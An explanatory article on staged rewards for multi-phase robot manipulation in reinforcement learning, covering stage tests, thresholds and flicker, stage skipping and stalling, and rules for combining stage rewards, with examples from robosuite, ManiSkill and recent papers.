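# Stage indicators and stage skipping in rewards for multi-phase robot manipulation

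## What a staged manipulation reward is

A staged manipulation reward is a scoring rule for training a robot arm on a task with several phases, such as picking up an object and putting it somewhere else. The rule assigns points to each phase, or stage, with a few for bringing the gripper to the object, more for grasping it, more again for lifting it, and the most for setting it down in the right place. Engineers use such rewards in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score and gradually shifts towards behaviour that scores well. Training often happens in a simulator, where an arm can drop an object many times with little harm.

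The score is the only feedback used in training. If a rule gives a higher score for holding the object in the air than for putting it down, training will tend to produce an arm that holds it in the air.

### The basic terms, in one task

As an example, an arm with a gripper must move a cube from a table into a bin beside it. A control program makes 20 decisions a second, and each attempt lasts 200 decisions, or ten seconds.

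The agent is the program that chooses the robot's actions. At each decision, or step, it receives the state, which is a description of everything that matters for what happens next, and responds with an action. Here the state includes the positions and speeds of the arm's joints, the opening of the gripper, and the locations of the cube and the bin. In *Support2Sim* (Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, a single action can move the hand by up to 2 cm, turn it by up to 10 degrees, and open or close the gripper. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. It is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts that network. After every action, the simulator advances by one step and returns a number, the reward for that step.

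An episode is one attempt at the task. It can end because time runs out or because the task reaches a terminal state, after which the agent can earn no more reward. A designer may make success terminal, or a failure such as the cube rolling off the table. In the cube example, the episode runs its full 200 steps unless stated otherwise, so the agent keeps earning reward while the cube is in the bin. Ending the episode at success would change the total reward considerably.

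What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from a given step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The example uses 0.99, so a reward one step away keeps 99% of its value and a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37%. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the rule of thumb that an agent with a discount factor of 1 − 1/T behaves as if it had roughly T steps left. For 0.99 that is 100 steps, or five seconds, which is half an episode.

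Suppose the reward is 1.0 at every step on which the cube is in the bin, and zero otherwise. An agent that gets the cube there at step 120 receives the reward 80 times, for a total of 16.5 when discounted back to the start. Getting it there at step 80, two seconds sooner, nearly doubles the discounted total to 31.4.

Returns vary from one episode to the next. The value of a state is the average return that a given policy earns from that state. If a policy places the cube at step 120 in half of its episodes and never places it in the others, the starting state has a value of about 8.3. Many algorithms estimate these values during training and use them to determine whether an action turned out better or worse than usual.

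### Why a payment for success alone is hard to learn from

The reward in that calculation is given only for success. Researchers call this a sparse reward, and they call one that also guides the robot along the way a dense reward. A sparse reward is attractive because the designer has to write only one test, and that test doesn't prescribe how the robot should do the job.

Even a single success test can go wrong. *Refined Policy Distillation* (Jülg, Burgard and Walter, 2025) tested general-purpose robot models on two simulated tasks in which the robot should pick up a tool and move a cube with it. The models had a suspiciously high success rate of 10 to 12%. They were pushing or pulling the cube without the tool, and the success test accepted this because it checked only how far the cube was from its goal.

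The larger difficulty comes at the start of training, when the policy acts mostly at random. Until an episode ends with the cube in the bin, every episode earns zero, so the reward gives the algorithm no way to rank them. As a made-up but plausible example, suppose random movement brings the gripper to the cube in one episode out of 20, one in 20 of those episodes leads to a grasp, and the same odds apply to lifting the cube, moving it over the bin and letting go. The first success then takes about 3.2 million episodes, or a year of simulated motion. *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (2026) describes the same problem in 16 simulated tasks, where the space to explore is vast and the policy's random actions rarely complete the task.

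After a first success, the algorithm must still work out which of a hundred or more decisions led to it. This credit assignment problem grows with the length of the task. In *ERA*'s (2025) experiments, adding intermediate rewards raised success on long household tasks from 46% to 60% but had a much smaller effect on shorter manipulation tasks.

How much a success-only reward hurts performance depends on what other help the agent gets. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies from scratch on PickCube, a simulated task similar to the cube example. The policy succeeded in 96% of test episodes when trained with a hand-written dense reward, but in only 1% with the success-only reward.

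*Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (He, Romero-Cano and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller difference on its own pick-and-place task. The policy reached 90% success after about 0.2 million steps with a staged reward and after 0.70 to 0.75 million with a success-only reward, and both versions ended near 100%. But only the success-only runs used hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a success at whatever it did achieve, so that even failures carry some information. With an obstacle added, the staged reward still sped up learning, though all versions levelled off at about 80%.

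Rewarding only success can fail to improve a policy even when it already succeeds occasionally. *RoboLongR* (2026) started with policies trained by imitation, which completed 7.8% of attempts on average across 18 tasks. Further training on success alone left them at 6.8%. A reward built from predicted stages and steadily rising progress raised the rate to 20.1%, and the full method, which also accounts for the order of events, raised it to 31.8%.

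### Paying for stages

Manipulation tasks offer an obvious remedy, since they break into steps that a person can name and a simulator can check. The cube example has five of them, with these payments per step:

| Stage | What earns the payment | Payment per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | the gripper is near the cube; nearer pays more | 0 to 0.1 |
| Grasp | the gripper holds the cube | 0.35 |
| Lift | the held cube is off the table; higher pays more | 0.35 to 0.5 |
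| Hover | the lifted cube is near the bin; nearer pays more | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Place | the cube is in the bin | 1.0 |

These stage rewards come from the pick-and-place task in robosuite, a simulation toolkit for robot manipulation. A stage's ceiling is the highest reward it can give, so the ceilings here increase from 0.1 to 0.35, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. When several conditions hold at once, as when a gripper that holds the cube is also near it, the agent's reward depends on how the designer combines the stage rewards.

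The rewards in the table replace one very unlikely discovery with several likelier ones. Moving towards the cube earns slightly more than moving away, so the agent can start learning to reach almost from the first episode. A gripper that stays near the cube will close on it by accident far more often than one that moves randomly over the tabletop. Once the agent grasps the cube regularly, it is likely to lift it by accident soon.

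Staged rewards date back to at least 2017, when Popov, Heess and colleagues rewarded a simulated arm by stage for stacking Lego bricks in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. Designers still divide tasks into stages differently. *DenseReward* (2026), which trains a model to score robot behaviour from camera images, lists reach, grasp, lift, move and place, with an optional return to rest. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) has seven numbered stages, from aligning the gripper with a handle to releasing the object at the goal.

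A staged reward does not guarantee that a policy will finish the task. Chopra and colleagues compared staged and success-only rewards on four tasks, including putting a banana on top of a cracker box. For each task they trained one policy with each reward and kept everything else the same. After about three million steps, the success-only policies could not reach the object from an ordinary starting position, although a quarter of their training episodes had begun with the object already in the gripper. The staged policies reached the object in all four tasks, and the banana policy lifted the banana and held it up in 119 of 128 test episodes, but none of the staged policies completed a placement. The tasks were feasible, since policies trained to imitate scripted demonstrations completed 91% of attempts on average. The experiment does not show whether the staged policies needed longer training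 or were held back by the reward itself.

### Paying for states, for entries and for improvements

A table of stages and reward amounts doesn't specify when the agent receives each reward. There are three possibilities, and the same amount, such as 0.35 for a grasp, means something quite different under each.

The designer can reward the agent for being in a state. In the cube example, the agent receives 0.35 at every step on which the gripper holds the cube. Yang and colleagues also give a reward at every step, based on the number of the current stage and the progress made within it.

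The designer can instead use an entry bonus, which rewards the agent for entering a state. The agent receives 0.35 once, on the step when the gripper goes from not holding the cube to holding it.

The third option is to reward improvement. The designer defines a measure of progress, and the reward at each step is the change in that measure, so a gain gives a positive reward, a loss gives a negative one, and no change gives zero. Some rewards mix the methods. The seven-stage reward for carrying objects gives a reward at each step while the gripper holds the handle, and in a later stage it also rewards the object's speed towards the goal, which is a way of rewarding improvement.

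Consider the grasp payment on its own, leave out discounting, and let the gripper close on the cube, hold it still for another 39 steps (about two seconds) and then lose it:

| Way of paying | Gripper closes on the cube | 39 more steps of holding | Cube slips out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the state | 0.35 | 13.65 | 0 | 14.00 |
| For the entry | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| For improvement | 0.35 | 0 | −0.35 | 0 |

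Any of the three can be Markovian, a property that standard algorithms rely on. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. It goes with a similar assumption about the world, stated in *Curriculum Learning with a Progression Function* (2020), that the state holds all the information relevant to the future, whatever the history of the task. An entry bonus can be Markovian because checking that a condition did not hold before and holds now involves only two neighbouring states. A bonus for the first grasp of the episode is not Markovian if the state doesn't record earlier grasps. A cube lying on the table looks the same whether or not the gripper has held it before, so identical situations would earn different rewards. The usual fix is to add the missing information to the state, for instance as a yes-or-no entry that records whether a grasp has already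 happened. The *Reinforcement Learning* overview notes that enlarging the state in this way can always restore the Markov property.

### Three failures

Stalling means staying in an intermediate stage because leaving it yields less reward or is too risky. For example, the gripper carries the cube to a point just above the bin and holds it there until the ten seconds are up.

A reward cycle is a loop of behaviour that earns net reward each time it repeats. For example, the gripper repeatedly picks up the cube and drops it back on the table, and the total reward rises each time.

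Stage skipping means reaching or triggering a later stage without passing through an earlier one. Yang and colleagues saw this when they removed their system's check for a secure grasp. The reward moved on to the next stage too soon, and the arm often travelled to the target with nothing in its gripper.

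## Defining the stages and the tests that detect them

To reward a robot by stage, a program must work out at every time step how far the task has progressed. The designer lists the stages and writes a stage indicator for each, a yes-or-no test of whether that stage's condition holds. A rule then combines the test results into a single stage number.

In a simulator, these tests can use privileged state, meaning exact quantities such as object positions and contact forces that a real robot may be unable to measure. Designers accept this because the policy needs the reward only during training.

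### A test for each stage

Suppose that the cube is 4 cm wide and that the bin stands against the table, with its rim level with the tabletop. The five stages could then have these tests:

| Number | Stage | The test is true when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reach | the midpoint between the fingertips is within 3 cm of the cube's centre |
| 2 | Grasp | both fingertips press on the cube with more than 0.5 newtons |
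| 3 | Lift | the cube's lowest corner is more than 2 cm above the tabletop |
| 4 | Hover | the cube's centre is above the opening of the bin and higher than its rim |
| 5 | Place | the cube is inside the bin, moves slower than 3 cm a second and touches neither fingertip |

The place test includes a speed limit so that a cube about to bounce out of the bin doesn't count as placed. It also includes a condition on the fingertips, which rules out a cube that the gripper lowers into the bin but never releases.

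Published code uses similar quantities. The simulation toolkit ManiSkill includes PickCube, the task mentioned earlier. Its *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* counts the cube as placed when it is within 2.5 cm of its goal, and the robot as still when its joints turn at less than 0.2 radians per second. ManiSkill's stacking task, in *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube*, uses the gripper's opening when it rewards letting go. OmniGibson's *grasp_reward*, from a simulator of household tasks, checks the simulator's record of which object is in the hand and has no contact threshold of its own.

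### From five answers to one stage number

There are two simple rules for computing the stage number. The highest-test rule takes the highest-numbered test that is true. The unbroken-chain rule counts upwards from reach and stops at the first test that is false. They agree while the gripper carries the cube normally, but can be far apart in other situations:

| Situation | Reach | Grasp | Lift | Hover | Place | Highest true test | Unbroken chain |
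|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper holds the cube on the table | yes | yes | no | no | no | 2 | 2 |
| Gripper holds the cube over the bin | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 4 | 4 |
| Cube is wedged between one finger and the palm, 5 cm up | yes | no | yes | no | no | 3 | 1 |
| Cube is in mid-air over the bin after a toss | no | no | yes | yes | no | 4 | 0 |
| Cube lies in the bin after a push over the table's edge | no | no | no | no | yes | 5 | 0 |
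| Cube lies in the bin after a normal carry and release | no | no | no | no | yes | 5 | 0 |

The highest-test rule counts the tossed cube as hovering although nothing holds it, and the wedged cube as lifted although it may fall at any moment. The unbroken-chain rule gives no credit for the height in either case, because the grasp test fails.

But the unbroken-chain rule fails at the end of a perfect attempt. To place the cube, the robot must let go of it, which turns off the grasp test and cancels every later stage, so the stage number drops to 0 just as the robot succeeds. A designer who wants this rule therefore has to let the place test override it. Even then, a cube released 10 cm above the floor of the bin takes about three steps to fall, and the stage number is at most 1 during the fall. If the reward follows the stage number, the agent loses up to 0.7 per step for those steps, so letting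 go seems like a bad move until the agent has learned what comes next.

Neither rule can distinguish the pushed cube from the carried one, because all five test results are the same for both. Telling them apart requires a record of the earlier grasp, which a later section discusses. Whether the difference matters depends on the task. In PickCube, the reward for moving the cube towards its goal requires a grasp, but the success test doesn't. The goal's height is random, up to 30 cm above the cube's resting position. In about one episode in 12, the goal is at most 2.5 cm above that position, low enough for a push to succeed.

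### Thresholds and flicker

Most of these tests compare a measurement with a threshold. A loose threshold for placing accepts near misses, but random movement may almost never satisfy a tight one, in which case the robot rarely receives the reward for that stage, as happens with a success-only reward.

Good stage thresholds are hard to guess. In *InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote staged rewards for a humanoid robot, and a numerical optimiser adjusted the constants in them, including the stage thresholds. The robot's average success rate across eight kinds of task was 86.5% with the optimiser and 51.6% without it. The optimiser also set the weights of the reward terms, so it is not known how much of the difference came from the thresholds.

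If the reward stops improving exactly at a stage's threshold, the object tends to end up there, and a slight movement changes the result of the stage test. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.two_robot_pick_cube*, by contrast, one robot pushes a cube towards another, and the reward keeps rising until the cube is 5 cm past the line at which the stage counts as complete.

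An indicator flickers when it switches on and off although the situation has hardly changed. Grasp tests are prone to this because the simulator calculates contact forces afresh at each instant, and a tiny shift between two hard surfaces can make the force vanish for one step. As a made-up example, let the gripper hold the cube from step 2 to step 9 and then drop it. Over 12 steps, the weaker of the two fingertip forces is, in newtons:

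0, 0.8, 0.9, **0.3**, 0.8, 0.9, **0**, 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0, 0

With a single threshold of 0.5 newtons, the grasp test turns off at steps 4 and 7 although the cube never leaves the gripper. One remedy is to turn the test on above 0.5 newtons but off only below 0.1. Another is to set a minimum duration, so that the test switches only after the force has been past the threshold for two steps in a row.

| Grasp test | Steps on which it is on | Times it turns on | Total at 0.35 per step | Total at 0.35 per entry |
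|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detection | 2 to 9 | 1 | 2.80 | 0.35 |
| One threshold | 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 3 | 2.10 | 1.05 |
| Separate on and off thresholds | 2 to 6, 8, 9 | 2 | 2.45 | 0.70 |
| Minimum duration of two steps | 3 to 10 | 1 | 2.80 | 0.35 |

Flicker lowers the total when the agent earns reward for every step of holding, but triples it when the agent earns an entry bonus. Separate thresholds fix the weak reading at step 4 but not the complete loss of contact at step 7, because zero is below any threshold. The minimum duration fixes both but delays the reaction by one step. This delay has to stay short, because with a minimum of ten steps the agent would keep earning the grasp reward for almost half a second after throwing the cube away.

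Both remedies also make the test's result depend on earlier readings. For example, a force of 0.3 newtons leaves the result unchanged, whether it was on or off. To keep the reward Markovian, the designer must add the current result to the state, along with any step counter.

If contact flickers off for one step while the gripper is holding the cube over the bin, the unbroken-chain rule makes the stage number drop from 4 to 1 and then return to 4, while the highest-test rule keeps it at 4.

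A single bad reading can end an episode as well as change its reward. *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (Turcato, Iovino and colleagues, 2025) prints reward code written by the language model GPT-4 in a system called ARCHIE. The code for stacking one cube on another ends the episode in failure if either finger loses contact for one step, which lasts a hundredth of a second. In the code for passing a box from the left gripper to the right, success requires the left fingers to be off the box for 50 steps, but the count never resets when they touch the box again, so the steps don't have to be consecutive.

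### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Some tests work as written but measure a proxy, a quantity that usually accompanies the stage. Height is a common proxy for a grasp because a cube 5 cm above the table is normally in the gripper, but the cube can also be in flight or balanced on top of a finger.

One of ARCHIE's tasks is to grasp a blue cube with both fingers and raise it by 5 cm, but the success test checks only the height. The omission came from the human's instructions, which described the grasp but defined success as the cube being 5 cm up. The rest of the reward partly compensates, because the success bonus grows with the number of fingers touching the cube. By the printed formula, a two-finger lift earns a bonus of about 60,500 and a cube flicked upwards with no finger on it earns about 500, though both pass the success test. For lifting a box with two arms, the instructions included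 finger contact in the definition of success, and GPT-4's test checks for it.

A height test can also track the wrong point on the object. Simulators normally report the position of an object's centre, and *ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues) repeatedly reminds the language models that write its rewards of this. The centre of the 4 cm cube is 2 cm above the table when the cube lies flat, so a designer might count the cube as lifted once its centre is above 2.5 cm. But a finger that tips the cube onto one edge raises its centre to 2.8 cm while the cube is still on the table.

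Tracking the centre of the face that starts at the bottom is worse, because turning the cube upside down raises that point from 0 to 4 cm. Popov and colleagues ran into this kind of error in their Lego-stacking work, where an arm learned to flip a brick because the reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. The lift test in the cube example uses whichever corner is lowest at the time, so neither trick passes it.

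Leaving out a coordinate has a similar effect. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pull_cube*, the success test uses only the horizontal distance between the cube and its goal, which is reasonable for pulling a cube along a table. In the cube example, the same test would count a cube held over the bin as placed, so the agent would earn 1.0 per step without letting go.

### When the policy has less information than the reward

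Tests based on privileged state can be exact even when the policy works from camera images. In PickCube, the reward always uses the cube's exact position. A policy trained on images doesn't receive that position, but it does receive 128-by-128-pixel images, the positions of the gripper and the goal, and the result of the grasp test.

Suppose the policy received only camera images. At half a metre from a camera with PickCube's 90-degree field of view, one pixel covers about 8 mm, so two fingertips touching the cube look almost the same as two fingertips 1 mm away from it. Yet the reward is 0.35 when they touch and at most 0.1 when they don't, a difference that acts as noise in training. If the two cases are equally common, the best reward prediction for that picture is about 0.22, which is wrong in both cases. The picture also gives the policy no reliable basis for choosing between lifting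 and continuing to close the gripper.

More accurate tests don't help here, because the policy would still lack the information. PickCube avoids the problem by giving the policy the result of the grasp test. According to a comment in the code, people imitate this on real robots by checking whether the gripper can close fully. If the fingers stop 4 cm apart, something is probably between them. Designers can also choose thresholds coarse enough for the camera to resolve, or train a detector to recognise the stages from images, as a later section describes.

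Xu and colleagues had a related problem with a humanoid that had to follow a recorded movement. The controller received positions relative to the robot's own body, so it could not detect that the robot was slowly drifting from the intended path. The language model produced a reward that corrected for the drift, and success rose from 60% to 72%. *GenDexHand* (2025) generates training tasks for robot hands. Its language model writes the extra observations for the policy as well as the reward and the success test, so it can at least match them to one another.

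### Stages and tests written by language models

ROSETTA revises a robot's reward after a person watches the robot and comments in ordinary language, for instance by asking it to slow down or use the other bin. GPT-4o plans the stages from the comment, a summary of what the robot did, and the simulator code, which includes the old reward. Each stage must be a single change in the world, such as the bottle being inside the drawer, rather than an action. Another model, o1-mini, turns the plan into code.

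The models then review the code against a list of known mistakes. One is to reward approaching a target only once the robot has arrived, which gives it no guidance on the way. Another is to stop rewarding a grasp after the robot has delivered the object and let go, which is also why the unbroken-chain rule fails at the end of a good attempt.

Srivastava and colleagues tested ROSETTA on 116 comments in five simulated settings. The trained policies had an average success rate of 87%, and people were more satisfied than before in 86% of cases. When the system skipped planning stages, satisfaction scores were 22% lower.

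One weakness of the success rate is that the language model also writes the success test. When a request was worded unusually, the model sometimes ignored most of it and returned a nearly unchanged reward, so the policy scored well on the wrong task. Human ratings exposed these cases. The ratings and success rates also disagreed in the other direction, since 27% of the policies that people chose had success rates below 50%.

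Some of ROSETTA's failures came from the geometry of the tests. In one case, the model placed the target for picking up an apple 10 cm too high. The robot learned the task anyway, partly by luck. The model then copied the error into the next version of the reward, and the robot kept trying to pick up the apple without lowering its gripper far enough, with a success rate of zero.

Other failures occurred because the reward had no memory of what had happened earlier. One request was to pause 2 cm above a ball and then continue down, but the reward could not distinguish a gripper that had yet to pause from one that had finished pausing. The most successful policies stopped above the ball and stayed there.

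ARCHIE requires more from its user, who must describe the task and define success and failure. GPT-4 receives this description with the simulator code, some general advice and a worked example, and writes the reward and tests in one go. Turcato and colleagues tried it on ten simulated tasks with one or two arms. Policies trained with ARCHIE's rewards made progress on all ten tasks and reached high success rates on most, whereas those trained with a simple hand-written reward based on distances solved only a few.

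The printed code nevertheless contains a serious error. In a task where the robot lowers a vial into a centrifuge, the failure check is inverted. The test reports success only when the vial is low enough and the robot has also failed, either by losing its grip or by moving the vial too far sideways. The published success rates probably come from the same tests, and if so, they could not reveal the mistake. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) automatically checks that generated code runs and returns output of the right shape and type, but the centrifuge code would pass those checks.

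Xu and colleagues reduce this risk by fixing the success criteria before the language model starts revising the reward. With the model's initial rewards, 32.2% of attempts succeeded, and tuning the constants raised this only to 34.6%. Repeatedly revising the stages and tests, guided by simulated trials, raised it to 86.5%. The success rate was 44.7% when the model had to put everything into a single stage.

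A reward can fail even when its stage tests are sound. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write one function that returns the number of the current stage from the current state and another that measures overall progress. Rewarding improvements in progress, with a bonus for success, led to nearly 100% success on two difficult tasks where other methods stayed below 15%. In a comparison on other tasks, they used the progress value itself as the reward at every step. The total reward kept rising during training, but the success rate rose at first and then fell.

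## Combining the stage rewards: sum, maximum or current stage only

When the gripper holds the cube high over the bin, the reach, grasp, lift and hover tests are all true at once. Each stage has its own reward, so the designer needs a rule for combining them into the single number the agent receives at that step. Designers mostly add the stage rewards, take the largest, or use only the current stage's reward, and these rules can encourage opposite behaviour even when the stage rewards are the same.

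### The three rules on the same states

Let pₖ(s) be the reward for stage k in state s. It is zero whenever the stage's test is false, except in the reach stage, which gives a small reward at any distance to encourage the gripper to move closer.

The summed reward adds up all the payments:

R(s) = p₁(s) + p₂(s) + p₃(s) + p₄(s) + p₅(s)

The max-over-stages reward pays only the largest of them:

R(s) = max{p₁(s), p₂(s), p₃(s), p₄(s), p₅(s)}

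The current-stage reward first works out the stage number c, and then pays for that stage alone:

R(s) = p_c(s)

In the table below, c follows the highest-test rule, so a tossed cube counts as hovering.

| State | Reach | Grasp | Lift | Hover | Place | Sum | Maximum | Current stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open gripper surrounds the cube on the table | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
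| Gripper holds the cube on the table | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Gripper holds the cube high above the table | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gripper holds the cube high over the bin | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | **1.65** | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Cube is in mid-air over the bin after a toss | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Cube lies in the bin, gripper has moved away | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.0 | 1.0 |

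Under the sum, holding the cube over the bin earns 1.65 per step and placing it earns 1.0, because placing it turns off four stage rewards and turns on one that is smaller than the four combined. Suppose the gripper arrives over the bin at step 80, with 120 steps left. Holding on until the end then earns 115.6 in discounted reward, while letting go at once earns 70.1, ignoring the time the cube takes to fall. Holding on is a case of stalling, and a better learning algorithm only makes the arm do it more reliably.

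Under the maximum, holding on yields 49.0 and letting go still yields 70.1. This is the rule robosuite documents for PickPlace, the task from which the example takes its stage rewards. The reward is the largest of the reaching, grasping, lifting and hovering rewards until the object is in the bin, and 1.0 after that.

The conflict is sharper in the same toolkit's TwoArmHandover task, where one arm picks up a hammer and passes it to another, so the first arm has to release the grasp it was rewarded for. The stage rewards are up to 0.25 for reaching, 0.5 for the first arm's grasp, 1.0 for lifting, 1.0 to 1.25 for bringing the handle near the second arm, 1.5 when both arms grip the hammer in the air, and 2.0 when only the second arm holds it. The documented rule takes the maximum, so completing the handover raises the reward from 1.5 to 2.0. If the stage rewards were summed instead, the total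 would be up to 4.5 per step while both arms gripped the hammer, and completing the handover would cut it to little more than 2.0.

### How the payments must be ordered

These examples point to a general condition. For every stage k, the lowest total reward in the next stage must be at least the highest total reward in this one:

min R(s) over states in stage k + 1 ≥ max R(s) over states in stage k

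PickPlace meets the condition under the maximum because each stage's range starts at or above the end of the previous one. Where two ranges touch, entering the new stage doesn't lower the reward, and progress within that stage then raises it. Under the sum, the same stage rewards meet the condition through hovering but violate it at the last step. Raising the place reward from 1.0 to at least 1.65 would fix this.

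A small drop in reward between two intermediate stages does not necessarily stop the policy from advancing, because the return also includes later rewards. It is a bigger problem if the final stage has a lower reward than an earlier one, because a longer planning horizon then only makes the earlier stage more attractive if the episode runs its full length. The condition also compares only single steps, so it ignores the risk of dropping the cube on the way and what happens if success ends the episode.

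The maximum and the current-stage reward gave identical results in the table because the ranges are in order and c is the highest true test. They differ when the ranges overlap. Suppose a designer mistakenly lets the hover reward run from 0.3 to 0.7 instead of from 0.5 to 0.7. As the gripper carries a high cube across the edge of the bin, the current-stage reward drops from 0.5 to 0.3, which penalizes progress. The maximum stays at 0.5 because it still counts the lift reward, so it gives no guidance until the hover reward passes 0.5, halfway through its range.

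Stage rewards that work under one combination rule can be useless under another. In robosuite's Lift task, where the robot only has to raise a cube, the reward is the sum of up to 1 for reaching, 0.25 for grasping and 1 for lifting. The total is about 1 when the gripper is around the cube, 1.25 after a grasp and 2.25 after a lift. If the reward were the maximum instead of the sum, it would be about 1 in all three situations, and the agent would have no reason to close the gripper.

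### When adding is safe

The sum works in Lift because the robot never has to undo an earlier stage. When the cube is in the air, the gripper is still near it and holding it, so the robot collects every stage reward at once. TwoArmLift, in which two arms raise a pot by its handles, has the same property. Each arm earns up to 0.5 for reaching and 0.25 for grasping, and the pot's height contributes up to 1.5. The maximum total is 3.0, the same as in the success-only version of the task.

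*FOCUS* (2026) uses a longer sum of this kind to train a robot to lift a cube and move it to a goal position. Reaching has a weight of 10 and grasping 8. Two height terms have weights of 15 and 5, and two terms for closeness to the goal have weights of 16 and 10. If each term peaks at 1, the total climbs from 18 for a good grasp to 38 for a lifted cube and 64 for a cube at its goal. The goal terms apply only when the cube is at a height of at least 4 cm, so the robot can't earn them by sliding the cube along the table.

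A sum can also be safe if a fixed reward replaces it on success. In robosuite's Door task, reaching for the handle and turning it give up to 0.25 each, and an open door gives 1.0 whatever the arm is doing. The agent can then let go of the handle without losing reward, because the most it could get before the door opened was 0.5.

In robosuite's Stack task, where the robot puts a red block on a green one, the designers add payments that belong together and take the maximum over the groups:

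| Group | Payments in the group | Range when active |
|---|---|---|
| Reach and grasp | up to 0.25 for reaching, plus 0.25 for grasping | 0 to 0.5 |
| Lift and align | 1 for lifting, plus up to 0.5 for lining up the blocks | 1 to 1.5 |
| Stack | 2 for a stacked block | 2 |

Reaching and grasping don't conflict, so adding their rewards is harmless. Releasing the red block conflicts with grasping it, and taking the maximum removes that conflict. Under a plain sum, holding the red block in line above the green one would earn 2.0, the same as the stack reward alone. Whether releasing it earned more would then depend on whether the lift and align tests still applied to a released block.

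There is another way to rescue the sum, which is to go on paying for finished stages even when their tests have turned false. *Learning Transferable Motor Skills with Hierarchical Latent Mixture Policies* (2021) does this for stacking and for building a pyramid. Each stage has a score from 0 to 1. The latest stage with a score above zero counts as the current one, and all earlier stages receive a full 1. For stacking, the total is then divided by the number of stages, N:

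R(s) = (c − 1 + score of stage c) / N

With the five stages of the cube example, a perfect hover earns (3 + 1)/5 = 0.8 and a placed cube earns 1.0. Opening the gripper doesn't lower the reward, because the grasp stage stays credited. But crediting earlier stages this way makes the reward sensitive to small errors in later stages, since even a tiny score there credits everything before it. Most of the stacking stages therefore also require a grasp. In a sparser version, a stage gives reward only once its score exceeds 0.95.

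### What finished stages should go on paying

Giving full reward for finished stages satisfies the ordering condition, but it can still slow learning. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* tested this on a simple task in which a legged robot had to touch four points in turn with its gripper. In one version, each completed stage kept giving its maximum reward. Training got stuck at stage 3 for about 3,000 iterations because the large rewards from earlier stages masked the small initial rewards for stage 4. In another version, completed stages dropped to their minimum reward. That policy never got past stage 1, as the ordering condition predicts, because finishing a stage reduced the robot's reward.

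The full method in that work is a sum whose weights change between episodes. If an episode ends in stage 3, the method multiplies the weights of the stage 3 rewards by a constant for the next episode, up to a cap, and divides all the other weights by the same constant, down to a floor. On the pick-and-place task with one robot, it succeeded in 93.6% of 500 simulated trials. The version based on the older full-credit rule stalled after stage 4 and never succeeded.

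Two of this system's rewards could also cancel each other out in a sum with fixed weights. One, for the lifting stage, rewards the height of the object up to a maximum. The other, for the lowering stage, rewards how far the object is below a maximum height. Both have a maximum weight of 100. If both ran at full weight with the same maximum height, their sum would be constant at every height below it, and the robot would gain nothing by lifting or lowering the object. Changing the weights avoids this, but the same state then earns different rewards in different episodes.

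### What the maximum costs

Under the maximum, only the largest stage reward has any effect. Suppose the gripper is holding the cube over the bin and the cube starts to slide between the fingertips. The reach reward falls as the cube's centre moves away, so under the sum the agent loses a little reward at each step and can learn to correct its grip. Under the maximum, the reward stays at 0.7 until the cube is falling, so the agent can still learn from the drop in reward, but the drop comes late.

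The same happens with height. Once the hover reward exceeds 0.5, the lift reward no longer matters, and the cube can sink almost to the rim of the bin without reducing the overall reward. Under the sum, sinking would reduce the reward by up to 0.15 per step. This penalty is useful while the arm is carrying the cube but unhelpful when the arm has to lower it into the bin, so the designer may prefer to do without it.

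The other drawback of the maximum is that it gives the full reward for a later stage however the agent got there. In the table, tossing the cube over the bin earns 0.7 under the maximum, the same as carrying it there carefully. Under the sum, the toss earns 1.2 and the carry earns 1.65, so holding the cube is still better. A designer who uses the maximum therefore needs gates, which are conditions that withhold a later stage's reward unless an earlier stage also holds. robosuite's PickPlace rewards lifting only if the gripper holds the object, and hovering only if the object is lifted. With these gates, a tossed cube earns at most the reward for reaching.

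Like the unbroken-chain rule, gates are sensitive to flicker. One failed contact reading over the bin cuts the reward from 0.7 to 0.1 for that step.

### Writing a separate reward for each stage

The current-stage reward gives the designer more freedom, because a later stage can pay for the opposite of what an earlier one required. ManiSkill's cube-stacking code calculates the reaching reward first and then overwrites it whenever a later test is true:

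| Latest condition that is true | Reward before scaling |
|---|---|
| None; the gripper approaches the cube | 0 to 2 |
| The gripper holds the cube | 4 to 5, rising as the cube nears its target |
| The cube is on top of the other cube | 6 to 7, rising as the gripper opens and the cube comes to rest |
| Success: the cube is on top, still and released | 8 |

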